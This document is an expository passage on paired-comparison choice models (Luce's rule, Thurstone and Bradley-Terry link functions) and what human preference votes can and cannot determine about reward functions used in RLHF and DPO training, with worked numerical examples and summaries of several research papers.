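Here F stands for perceived dissimilarity, not a link function. The only well-behaved solution is F(x) = K log(x), where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. If doubling a weight adds one unit of sensation, quadrupling it adds two. Fechner measured the magnitude of a sensation from the absolute threshold o, the weakest stimulus a person can detect. The sensation from stimulus a then has magnitude K log(a/o), which is zero when a = o.

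Weber's law concerns how often people judge one stimulus greater than another, and Fechner's principle concerns how different the two seem. Dzhafarov and Colonius stress that either can hold without the other. Similarly, equal gaps between fitted reward scores mean equally lopsided votes, but interpreting them as equal differences in quality requires a further assumption.

Under Weber's law, multiplying a stimulus x by λ also multiplies by λ the stimulus that people can tell from x at a given level of discriminability s. Gselmann, Doble and Hsu (2025) write this as ξ_s(λx) = λ ξ_s(x), where ξ_s(x) is the second stimulus. They also discuss a generalisation, Iverson's law of similarity, in which multiplying x by λ may multiply the second stimulus by a different factor and may change the level of discriminability. Choices that follow this broader law need not depend on ratios alone.

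### What three-way choices reveal about the noise

Gumbel noise produces Luce's rule. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) shows that whether Luce's rule implies Gumbel noise depends on how many options people choose from.

Votes on pairs cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel. They determine only the distribution of ε2 - ε1, which must be logistic, and several noise distributions have logistic differences. One is the mirror image of the Gumbel, with its longer tail on the left. Another comes from a 1964 construction by Laha and has no obvious relation to the Gumbel. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. Pairs are enough to identify the noise in Thurstone's model, where the differences are normal, because Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that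 if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal.

Choices among three options distinguish Gumbel noise from its mirror image. With the same strengths of 2, 1 and 1 for A, B and C, A beats each of the others in two thirds of pairwise choices under both distributions. When all three are on offer, Gumbel noise gives A a probability of 1/2, as Luce's rule requires, but mirrored Gumbel noise gives 8/15, or about 0.533. An experimenter would need about 900 three-way choices for this difference to reach two standard errors.

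Yellott proves that if every option receives an independent disturbance from the same distribution, Luce's rule holds for sets of three only if that distribution is a Gumbel, which he calls the double exponential. The theorem requires independence. Suppose that in each choice we add one random amount, such as the effect of the person's mood that day, to the totals of all the options. The disturbances are now correlated and need not be Gumbel, but the same option still wins because a shift shared by all the options doesn't affect the choice, even when its size is random.

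The Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, which causes trouble if annotators also pick the worst response. A natural extension of Luce's rule inverts the strengths to 1/2, 1 and 1, so people pick A as the worst with probability 1/5. But if they pick the response with the lowest noisy total, with Gumbel noise, the probability is 1/6. Picking the lowest total is the same as reversing every sign and picking the highest, and a reversed Gumbel is not a Gumbel. Luce had already proved that no model with independent noise of this kind gives his rule for both best and worst choices unless all options are equally good. To avoid this, Yellott suggests reversing the scores but not the noise.

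He also derives the Gumbel distribution from an assumption that looks weaker than Luce's axiom. If someone is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same when the host offers ten identical servings of each instead. Among models with independent noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this for any number of servings. The largest of ten Gumbel noise terms also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log(10), and the shift cancels because it is the same for all three drinks.

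The assumption is harmless, but independence is doubtful here. If the three drinks are equally attractive and only the coffee comes in ten cups, Luce's rule raises its probability from 1/3 to 10/12. This is because the model draws an independent disturbance for each cup, which gives coffee ten chances to have the highest utility. But someone who doesn't want coffee today is unlikely to choose it just because there are more cups. The same problem would arise in choices among more than two chatbot responses if some were nearly identical.

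### From scaling to Luce's rule

Invariance to rescaling does not determine F, so a further condition is needed to single out Luce's rule. Aczel, Maksa and colleagues (1997), in *Consistent aggregation of scale families of selection probabilities*, looked for one in how several people's choices combine. Maksa reports in *The solution of a system of functional equations related to selection probabilities* (1998) that their weaker conditions lead to a wide family of models, while stricter ones leave only Luce's.

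In that family, an option with strength v has probability ψ(vL), where ψ is a continuous increasing function and L is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Luce's rule is the case ψ(t) = t. For two options with strengths 2 and 1, Luce's rule gives the stronger option a probability of 0.667, while ψ(t) = t + √t gives it 0.608. Multiplying both strengths by ten makes L ten times smaller, so vL and the probabilities stay the same.

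A follow-up by Aczél, Gilányi and colleagues (1999), *Consistent Aggregation of Simply Scalable Families of Choice Probabilities*, treats options with two given measurements. In their example, a listener picks the loudest of several tone bursts, each with a perceived intensity x and a perceived duration y. Aczél and colleagues assume that the two measurements combine into a single strength, and that changing the unit of either one does not change the choice probabilities. Under mild technical conditions, the strength must then be x^a y^b for some constants a and b. Its logarithm is the score a log(x) + b log(y). The exponents are meaningful only because x and y are given, since an analyst who also fitted x and y could absorb the exponents into them.

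A condition on averaging finally singles out Luce's rule. Suppose one person's strengths for two responses are 4 and 1, and another's are 1 and 1. They pick the first response with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. The geometric means of their strengths are 2 and 1, so an "average person" would pick the first response with probability 0.667. Taking geometric means of the choice probabilities instead gives 0.632 for the first response and 0.316 for the second, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.667 again for the first. Aczél and colleagues prove that Luce's rule with exponents is the only rule in their family for which the two methods always agree.

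The condition is a reasonable way to construct an average person, but pooled votes do not follow it. If the two people each vote many times and an analyst pools their votes, the first response wins 65% of them, the ordinary average of 80% and 50%. A model fitted to the pooled votes would give a strength ratio of 1.86, not 2.

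## How much the shape of the link matters

All difference-based models ignore shifts and react to rescaling, so neither property helps an analyst choose between the logistic link and its rivals. They differ in the shape of the curve that turns gaps into probabilities. To compare shapes we first need a common unit, since the same vote gives different gaps under the logistic and normal links. Multiplying the normal gaps by about 1.7 brings the two scales into line. A cruder candidate is the linear link,

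P = 1/2 + d/4,

where d is the gap. The probability stays at 1 for gaps above 2 and at 0 for gaps below -2. At d = 0 the line is exactly as steep as the logistic curve. The table shows how often the better response wins.

| Gap (logistic units) | Logistic | Normal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 100% |
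| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% | 100% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.98% | 100% |

The logistic and normal links give win probabilities that differ by less than one percentage point at every gap. At large gaps, though, even that can be a large relative difference in how often the worse response wins. At a gap of 6, it wins about one vote in 400 under the logistic link, about one in 4,800 under the normal link, and none under the linear link. Each further unit of gap divides the worse response's win rate by about 2.7 under the logistic link and by an increasingly large factor under the normal link.

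### Predicting a third vote from two others

Votes on a single pair fit any link, but votes among three responses can favour one link over another. Because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, two of the votes determine the third:

P(A over C) = F(F⁻¹(P(A over B)) + F⁻¹(P(B over C))).

Here F⁻¹ turns a probability back into a gap. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) states this for every smooth, strictly increasing link.

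Suppose A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 75%. The predicted share of votes for A over C depends on the link. Under the logistic link the odds multiply, so 3 to 1 times 3 to 1 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. Under the normal link each gap is 0.674 in that link's unit, and their sum of 1.349 gives 91.1%. Under the linear link, adding 25 points to 50 twice gives 100%.

| Link | A over C, after 75% and 75% | C's upsets against A, after 99% and 99% |
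|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 90.0% | 1 in 9,802 |
| Normal | 91.1% | about 1 in 610,000 |
| Linear | 100% | never |

If A is preferred to B 99% of the time and B is preferred to C 99% of the time, the logistic and normal links both predict that A is preferred to C more than 99.98% of the time. However, the logistic link predicts that C is preferred to A about 62 times as often as the normal link does.

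Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1983 argument by Thomas Jech for multiplying odds. Suppose A and C never meet, and we must judge them by one comparison of A with B and one of B with C. If A beats B and B beats C, we count a win for A. If both results go the other way, we count a win for C, and otherwise we reserve judgment. With the 75% votes, A gets a win with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and C with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a ratio of 9 to 1. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold. The procedure is sensible, but annotators who compare A with C directly need not agree with its result.

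Collecting votes between A and C could distinguish the links. Even if both 75% figures were exact, it would take roughly 2,700 votes for the difference between 90.0% and 91.1% to reach two standard errors. In the 99% case, rejecting the logistic prediction at the usual 5% level would take about 30,000 votes with no upsets. Careless votes would make the test harder still. If annotators' attention lapses once in a thousand votes, as in Wilcox's tremble, C wins at least one vote in 2,000 on average, whatever the link. Upset rates at the extremes may therefore reflect lapses more than the tail of F.

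The linear link is much easier to reject. A single vote for C would do it.

### A new link changes the ratios between gaps

The factor of 1.7 might suggest that the logistic and normal links are one model in two units, like miles and kilometres. They aren't. A change of unit multiplies every gap by the same number, so it leaves the ratio of two gaps alone. A change of link does not:

| Majority | Logistic gap | Normal gap | Linear gap |
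|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.96 |
| Ratio of the two gaps | 4.18 | 3.45 | 1.96 |

Going from a logistic to a normal link multiplies the gap implied by a 75% majority by 0.61 and the gap implied by a 99% majority by 0.51. The link, as well as the votes, determines whether the second gap is four times as large as the first or only twice as large. A statement about the ratio of two gaps is therefore meaningful in Suppes and Zinnes's sense only once the link is fixed.

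### Can data tell the links apart?

The logistic and normal links belong to one family. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) derives it from a contest in which each side scores at random moments, at its own average rate, and the first to reach k points wins. The time a side needs to score k points follows a gamma distribution with shape k. When k = 1, a side's probability of winning is its rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is the Bradley-Terry model with rates as strengths. As k grows, the distribution of the logarithm of the waiting time approaches a normal distribution, and the model approaches Thurstone's. In the test with two 75% votes, the probability that A beats C varies by just over one percentage point across the family, from 90.0% at k = 1 to 90.5% at k = 2 and 91.1% in the limit, where the link is normal.

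Hal Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) examines whether data can separate such models. "Linear" in the title means that a model is built on score differences, not that its link is a straight line. Hamilton and colleagues rely on this paper and one by Chambers and Cox (1967) when they remark that the two fitted models usually come out very similar. That fits the arithmetic above, in which it takes thousands of votes on a single pair to detect a difference of one point. This similarity is weaker than the formal equivalence that Yellott analyses in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (1980), where the models are empirically indistinguishable. With enough votes on the right triples, an analyst could separate the logistic from the normal link.

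The choice of link matters little for predicting votes of the kind already collected, because the two links give similar predictions. It matters more for anyone who wants to use the reward gaps, because the links give different gaps between responses even though their predictions at 99% are within a percentage point of each other.

### Near-certain votes

The flat ends of the curve also make some predictions fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli give an example in which A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.02. Almost everyone prefers both A and C to B, so the predicted preference between A and C depends on a small difference between two large reward gaps. Under the logistic link, the gaps are 4.60 and 3.89, which puts A ahead of C by 0.70 and gives it a 0.67 probability of winning.

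Suppose that two training runs on the same data learn slightly different probabilities for A against B, 0.9999 in one and 0.9801 in the other. Each is about 1% away from the true 0.99, an error hardly visible in the training data, yet the first run then predicts 0.995 for A against C and the second predicts 0.50. (Xu and Kankanhalli report about 0.96 for the first run, but their formula gives 0.995.)

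The chain rule explains this. A small change in P(A over B) changes P(A over C) by the factor

F'(gap between A and C) / F'(gap between A and B),

where F' is the slope of the link. The logistic slope at probability P is P(1 - P), so the factor in the example is 0.2215/0.0099, or about 22. A smooth link that keeps increasing but never leaves the range from 0 to 1 has to flatten at both ends. The denominator can therefore come as close to zero as we like, and Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the factor can exceed any number, whichever such link one picks.

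The shape of the link still affects how unstable the predictions are. With the normal link, the factor in the example is 14, and the two runs predict 0.95 and 0.50. The linear link has a constant slope between its corners, so the factor is 1 and the predictions are 0.52 and 0.50. The theorem doesn't apply to the linear link because it stops increasing at a gap of 2, but this also means that it gives many upsets zero probability.

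The problem arises when two strong preferences nearly cancel. If they point the same way, as in the 99% and 99% example, A stays above 99.98% in any case. Xu and Kankanhalli's formula for the Bradley-Terry model implies that, if the two given probabilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the factor exceeds 2 in about 7% of combinations and 10 in about 0.3%. A dataset full of lopsided comparisons would contain a much larger share of these combinations.

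Xu and Kankanhalli also tested a language model. They wrote synthetic comparisons of a dog, a cat and a bird, in which one animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons and the second animal's share against the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No sample compared the first animal with the third. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, three times on each dataset using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons through the logistic link, without a separate reward model. When they asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred, the shares swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data, but not all of the swings occurred where the formula predicts. They suspect that existing biases in the model and difficulties in optimisation are responsible, so the test shows abrupt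 changes but doesn't tie all of them to the link.

They think developers can either represent strong preferences faithfully and accept a more fragile model, or weaken those preferences to make the model more robust. They also show that models for ranking three or more options have smaller sensitive regions, but such rankings cost more to collect.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give related advice in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, which is to compare responses that are fairly close in reward. When a network learns probabilities with some error, the error in the reward gap is roughly the error in the probability divided by P(1 - P). An error of one percentage point therefore shifts the gap by 0.04 near 50%, but by about 1 near 99%. Their analysis also gives a reason to include more distant pairs. Annotators label a pair correctly more often when the gap is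 large, so these pairs show more reliably which response is better. If scores are normally distributed and annotators follow the logistic link, 67% of labels are correct when the responses' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and 84% when it is about 3.2.

### The case for caring only about order

Perhaps the size of a gap doesn't matter at all. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model exists to find good responses, and that for this purpose it is enough to learn the reward up to any increasing transformation. They call the requirement order consistency. For any two responses, the learned scores have to point in the same direction as the true ones:

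(learned r1 - learned r2)(true r1 - true r2) > 0.

If this holds everywhere, a developer who samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score always keeps the best one. The logistic link, the normal link and any other increasing link would then be equally good, as long as training gets the order right.

The true order is unobservable, so Sun and colleagues measure agreement with annotators instead. They assume only that annotators are right at least half the time and more often when the gap is larger, which covers both the Bradley-Terry and the Thurstone model. They prove that a model that almost always agrees with such annotators also gets the true order right with high probability. However, the guarantee requires agreement with more than 85% of the annotators' choices, and no model can reach that on new pairs if annotators themselves split 73 to 27.

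If only order matters, a reward model doesn't need the pairwise structure of the Bradley-Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose labeling one response in each comparison "won" and the other "lost", then training an ordinary classifier to predict the label of a single response. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent, and its log odds serve as the reward. A developer can use any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the paired loss.

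Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs. The runs combined six language models (three open models and a fine-tuned version of each), two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation noise, four amounts of annotation, three reward models and five random seeds. The reward models were a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier using the same kind of network and one built from decision trees. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators. To score a run, they drew 500 responses per test prompt, let the trained reward model pick one, and used the reward model that had supplied the labels to measure how much the pick improved on the base model.

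The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as more labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. Error rates in the experiment ran from 5% to 38%, which Sun and colleagues consider realistic for people, so the classifiers did better over most of the realistic range.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment shows about links. First, the simulated annotators chose according to a logistic function of the true reward gap, so the Bradley-Terry model had exactly the right link. It still did worse in most conditions, so the cause must be something else, such as how well the paired loss handles noise in a limited sample. Second, picking the best of 500 responses uses only their order, so a reward model with badly distorted gaps would score just as well if it ranked the same response first.

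### When order is not enough

Distorted gaps do matter as soon as someone averages rewards. Suppose annotators prefer C to B in 99% of votes and B to A in 75%. One policy always answers with B. Another answers with C one time in five and with A the rest of the time. Relative to B, the second policy's average score is

0.2 × (gap between C and B) - 0.8 × (gap between B and A).

With the logistic gaps of 4.60 and 1.10, this comes to +0.04, so the second policy is better. With the normal gaps of 2.33 and 0.67, it comes to -0.07, so the first is better. C ranks above B and B above A under both links, and both reproduce the two votes perfectly. The better policy changes because the second wins only if the larger gap is more than four times the smaller one, and the ratio is 4.18 under the logistic link and 3.45 under the normal link. Reinforcement learning maximises this kind of average.

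A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model also makes the sizes of the reward gaps matter. The trained policy's probabilities contain the factor exp(r/β), where β is the KL coefficient, so the gaps determine how far the policy shifts towards each response. Tuning β can compensate for the unit of the rewards but not for the shape of the link. Suppose A, B and C start out equally likely, and a developer sets β so that C ends up ten times as likely as B. B then ends up 1.73 times as likely as A with the logistic gaps, and 1.95 times as likely with the normal ones.

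*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) makes the same point in general terms. If a developer fixes how far the policy may move from the starting model, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant or shifting them by an amount that depends on the prompt doesn't change the best policy. Other increasing transformations generally do. A method that matches only the direction of each preference still aligns the policy with some reward that ranks the responses correctly. Kallus calls this valuable, although the resulting policy may differ from the one the true reward would produce.

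### Estimating the link from the votes

If the size of the gaps matters and the link determines it, a developer could estimate the link from the data. Econometricians have fitted choice models with unknown links since the 1970s and 1980s, mostly with only a few coefficients. Kallus adapts their methods to training language models.

He starts from the same observation as DPO. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy gives

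r = β log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Between two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels. Every candidate policy therefore implies a gap for every comparison in the dataset, namely the difference between the two log ratios, up to the factor β. DPO puts this gap into the logistic function and maximises the likelihood of the votes. Kallus assumes only that the probability of a vote is some increasing function of the gap. The factor β then disappears into the unknown function, and the developer sets the policy's distance from the starting model after training. (He also gives conditions under which the votes pin down the policy.)

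His first method, profiled SPO, alternates between fitting the link and training the policy. It sorts all comparisons by the gap the current policy implies and finds the increasing curve that best fits the votes. Suppose there are five comparisons, from the smallest gap to the largest, and the first response lost, won, lost, won and won. An increasing curve can't fall, so the procedure averages the neighbours that are out of order and estimates winning probabilities of 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1. The policy then trains for some steps with this curve in place of the logistic function, and the program sorts and fits again. The fitted curve is a staircase, so it has little slope for training to follow.

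Orthogonalized SPO replaces the staircase with a local average. To estimate the probability at a given gap, it averages the votes on other comparisons with similar gaps, giving the closest ones the most weight. Kallus shows that small errors in this estimated curve have an even smaller effect on the policy, because they enter the error bound only through products of small terms. The method cannot distinguish a set of gaps from the same gaps with their signs reversed, since a falling curve fits the reversed gaps just as well. The developer has to check afterwards that larger gaps go with more wins, and flip the sign if they don't.

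Ranking SPO does not estimate the link. If the link is increasing, a comparison that the first response won should tend to have a larger implied gap than one it lost. The method therefore pairs won comparisons with lost ones and rewards the policy for giving the won comparison the larger implied gap. Taken one at a time, comparisons would show only whether each gap has the right sign. Pairing them also shows which gaps are larger, so the votes provide information about size even when the link is unknown.

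Counting correctly ordered pairs gives a step function, but gradient training needs a smooth one. In practice Kallus minimises log(1 + exp(-(s1 + s2))), where s1 and s2 are the winners' implied leads in the two comparisons. DPO's loss is log(1 + exp(-s1)). Kallus therefore also uses the logistic function, but to make training easier rather than as an assumption about annotators. Learning without estimating the link can also require more data. For one class of flexible policies, Kallus's guaranteed error shrinks with the sample size n roughly as n^(-1/4) for the orthogonalized method and n^(-1/12) for the ranking method. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the orthogonalized method and about 4,000 times as much for the ranking method. These guarantees cover idealised versions that find the exact optimum, which neural network training does not.

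To test the methods, Kallus simulated votes with a link that he could bend. For a gap u, the probability of a win was

0.5 σ(4(u - s)) + 0.5 σ(4(u + s)).

At s = 0 this is the logistic link. As the shift s grows, the curve flattens in the middle. Annotators would vote this way if they saw the responses in random order and gave the one they read first a bonus of s. At s = 1.5, a gap of 0.5 wins only 51% of votes, while a gap of 1.5 wins 75% and a gap of 2 wins 94%. An analyst who assumed the logistic link would infer from the 51% and the 94% that the larger gap is about 78 times the smaller one, when it is actually 4 times.

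Each simulated policy chose among ten actions after seeing 20 numbers describing the situation. Kallus trained on 1,000 comparisons and repeated the experiment 1,000 times, for shifts from 0 to 1.5. With the logistic link, all methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO's average reward fell. The ranking method still did well at small shifts but then declined too, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. Orthogonalized SPO did best throughout, and profiled SPO's performance barely changed with the shift.

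The bent link is a severe test. If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the bent link with s = 1.5 implies that they prefer A to C 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% under the logistic link and 91% under the normal link. DPO's decline is therefore evidence about badly wrong links, and gives no reason to expect a similar loss from using the logistic link on annotators who follow the normal one.

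Kallus then tested the methods on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, using 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset for preference training. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the true scores. Votes again came from the bent link, so the experiment tests the effect of a wrong link in a realistic training pipeline, not which link people follow. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus says to read the results qualitatively. The methods performed similarly under the logistic link, but DPO got worse as the link moved away from it, and the alternatives were more robust. Profiled and orthogonalized SPO gave noisier results than in the simulation. The ranking method was the most stable of the three alternatives, although it had declined at large shifts in the simulation.

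## What comparisons can and cannot determine about a reward

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value, and identified up to a transformation if the data would leave that transformation undetermined. A reward learned from comparisons is always identified only up to some transformation, even with unlimited votes on every pair of responses. How much remains undetermined depends on what the developer already knows about the link function and the noise.

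### A constant for every prompt, and perhaps a multiplier

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and start with the best case, in which the developer knows both the link F and the noise scale s. Unlimited votes give the exact probability P that people prefer y1 to y2. If F is strictly increasing, we can invert it:

r(x, y1) - r(x, y2) = s F⁻¹(P).

This fixes every gap between responses to the same prompt. To see what it leaves free, suppose that a second reward function r' gives the same probabilities. Its gaps must then equal those of r, so

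r'(x, y1) - r(x, y1) = r'(x, y2) - r(x, y2).

The two functions differ by the same amount at y1 and y2, and therefore at every response to x. Call this amount b(x). Then r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x), where b(x) can be any number and can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that these shifts leave the Bradley-Terry likelihood unchanged and concludes that the reward's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

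With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, there are 4,000 scores. Unlimited votes determine three independent gaps between scores for each prompt, or 3,000 in total, but leave one constant per prompt undetermined. Within a prompt, votes on A against B, B against C and C against D are enough to determine the gaps for all six pairs, so the developer doesn't need votes on the other three.

If the developer knows the link but not the noise scale, P fixes only the ratio of the gap to s. Suppose that r with noise scale s and r' with noise scale s' both fit the votes. Their gaps satisfy

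(gap in r')/s' = (gap in r)/s,

so every gap in r' is c = s'/s times the corresponding gap in r. The argument above, applied to r' and c r, gives r'(x, y) = c r(x, y) + b(x). The multiplier c is the same for all prompts as long as the noise scale is. If annotators are noisier on some prompts than on others by unknown amounts, each prompt has its own multiplier as well as its own constant.

### Why noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones

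*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) covers what comparisons leave undetermined about a reward in a more general setting. An agent moves through a series of states and receives a reward for each step. The sequence is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with each successive reward discounted by another factor of γ, between 0 and 1. People compare two trajectories, or two fragments of trajectories, by their returns. Under "Boltzmann noise", their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with returns as scores and a known noise scale.

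| Comparisons (theorem) | What unlimited data leave free |
|---|---|
| Fragments, Boltzmann noise (3.8) | nothing |
| Complete trajectories, Boltzmann noise (3.9) | one constant added to all returns |
| Fragments, no noise (3.10) | at least a multiplier, and in some environments far more |
| Complete trajectories, no noise (3.11) | at least a multiplier and a constant for the returns |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories (3.12) | exactly a multiplier and a constant for the returns |

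(Rewards for steps that never occur in the compared sequences remain free as well.)

Comparisons can fix the zero of a reward when one of the options has a known return. The proof of Theorem 3.8 compares a single step with a fragment that contains no steps, which has a return of zero by definition. If people prefer the step with probability P, its reward is s log(P/(1 - P)), which is 0.99 when s = 1 and P = 0.73. Chatbot comparisons have no option with a known score, because even an empty answer is a response whose score is unknown.

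Complete trajectories have no anchor either, so Theorem 3.9 leaves a constant undetermined. It also leaves open how the return divides into rewards for single steps. Potential shaping moves reward between steps by adding γΦ(next state) - Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state. If a trajectory has rewards of 1 and 2 and γ = 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Setting Φ = 1 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards to 1.9 and 1, and the return is still 1.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8. In general, all the added terms in the return cancel except -Φ(starting state).

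For a chatbot, the starting state is the prompt. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting states, so Φ must have the same value at every starting state, and only one constant is left undetermined. If people compare only trajectories with the same starting state, Φ can have a different value at each starting state, and -Φ(x) is the b(x) derived above.

Theorem 3.10 covers people who never make a mistake. Their choices stay the same when all rewards are multiplied by any positive constant. Whether other changes to the rewards also preserve their choices depends on the environment, and Skalse and colleagues give an example for each extreme. In one, an agent can choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1 + γ. Doing the first action twice returns as much as doing the second once, so people are indifferent, and this tie fixes the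 ratio of the rewards. In the other example, the first step has a positive reward and all later steps have none. People prefer any sequence that includes the first step to any that doesn't, whether its reward is 1 or 1,000. Noiseless comparisons therefore reveal the order of the returns, plus any reward ratios that follow from adding rewards together.

Developers can still learn a usable reward from comparisons, even though the comparisons don't determine its scale. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with linear programming, a method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

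Annotators' mistakes make it possible to estimate the size of the reward gap between two responses. If two pairs of responses have gaps of 1 and 3, perfect annotators pick the better response every time in both pairs, so their votes don't distinguish the gaps. Annotators with logistic noise and s = 1 pick the better response 73% of the time in the first pair and 95% in the second.

Noise in the comparisons helps determine the size of reward gaps when the error rate varies with the gap in a way the analyst knows. Under the constant-error model with a 10% error rate, a pair with a small gap and a pair with a large one would both split 90 to 10, so even unlimited votes would show only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on the precise structure of Boltzmann noise and on having enough data to learn each probability exactly. They also concede that real people are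 unlikely to match the assumed process perfectly.

Lotteries can measure the gaps between returns without a link function. Suppose someone is indifferent between trajectory B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability 0.25 and A otherwise. If the person maximises expected return, B's return lies a quarter of the way from A's to C's. Returns of 0, 1 and 4 fit, as do 10, 12 and 18, so the return is an interval scale in Stevens's classification. This method replaces an assumption about noise with the assumption that people maximise expected return. It would also give annotators the unusual task of choosing between one chatbot answer and a random draw from two others.

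Skalse and colleagues show that Boltzmann comparisons are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the environment where people made them. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, which is not always sufficient when actions have uncertain outcomes. For example, choosing between a likely small gain and an unlikely large one requires knowing how much larger the second gain is.

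### Identifying the scores when the link is unknown

Boltzmann noise is a strong assumption, and Kallus proves that comparisons can determine much of the cardinal information without it. If the comparisons are varied enough and all share the same increasing link, whatever its shape, they identify the scores up to a constant b(x) for each prompt and one positive multiplier shared by all prompts.

Votes can be used to build a scale for reward gaps, an idea that resembles Fechner's problem. If A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 75%, the two gaps must be equal under any strictly increasing link, so the gap between A and C is twice as large. A's vote share against C is then the probability that corresponds to a doubled gap. It might be 90%, as under the logistic link, or 91%, as under the normal link. Any other pair with the same vote share also has the doubled gap. Repeating this with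 smaller and larger gaps adds more points to the scale.

Kallus's proof makes this precise. Suppose that the true scores r and some other scores h both reproduce all the votes, each with its own link. A larger gap in h then always goes with a larger gap in r, so there is an increasing function m such that

gap in r = m(gap in h).

Now take three responses to one prompt. Let u be the gap in h between the first and the second, and v the gap between the second and the third. The gap between the first and the third is u + v. Gaps in r add up in the same way, so

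m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. It implies m(2u) = 2m(u), m(u/2) = m(u)/2, and in general m(qu) = q m(u) for every fraction q. Since m never decreases, it must follow the same straight line between the fractions, so m(u) = a u for some constant a. This rules out m(u) = u³, for example, which maps a gap of 1 to 1 but a gap of 2 to 8 instead of 2. If we pick a reference response y0 for each prompt x and set b(x) = r(x, y0) - a h(x, y0), then r(x, y) = a h(x, y) + b(x) for every response y.

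The straight line follows only if the equation holds for enough values of u and v. Kallus requires, for any gap u in the relevant range and any sufficiently small v, three responses to the same prompt that have these gaps and can all appear in comparisons with one another. Three responses alone aren't enough. If their true scores are 0, 1 and 2.5, the three gaps are 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 give gaps of 1, 2 and 3, in the same order, so with a suitable link they fit the same votes. Further responses in between would rule this out. With only two possible responses per prompt, there are no gaps to add, so the argument doesn't apply.

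Having the same link for all comparisons is equally important. Kallus notes that if the developer knows only that the noise in each comparison has a median of zero, so that the better response wins at least half the votes, the developer can learn little more than the sign of each reward gap. The table lists what remains undetermined about the reward in each case if the developer collects comparisons only within prompts.

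| What the developer knows | What stays free |
|---|---|
| link and noise scale | b(x) for each prompt |
| link, with one unknown noise scale | b(x) for each prompt and one multiplier |
| link, with an unknown noise scale for each prompt | b(x) and a multiplier for each prompt |
| one common link of unknown shape, with rich triples | b(x) for each prompt and one multiplier |
| only that the better response wins more often | any change that keeps the order within each prompt |

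With unlimited data, comparisons therefore determine as much about the reward when the shape of the link is unknown as they do when only the noise scale is unknown. Kallus's training methods depend on this result.

### One label per pair

Actual preference data are limited. Sun and colleagues say that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. They contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log(N) comparisons.

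Suppose the only data is one annotator's choice of A over B, and the model can choose any gap d, the reward of A minus the reward of B. The logistic loss is -log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

| Gap d | Predicted probability of the observed vote | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

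Statisticians call preference data separable if some reward function gives the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one in every pair. Multiplying that function by a larger number lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite scale is best. Likewise, when 100 annotators vote unanimously for one response, no finite gap between the two rewards is best.

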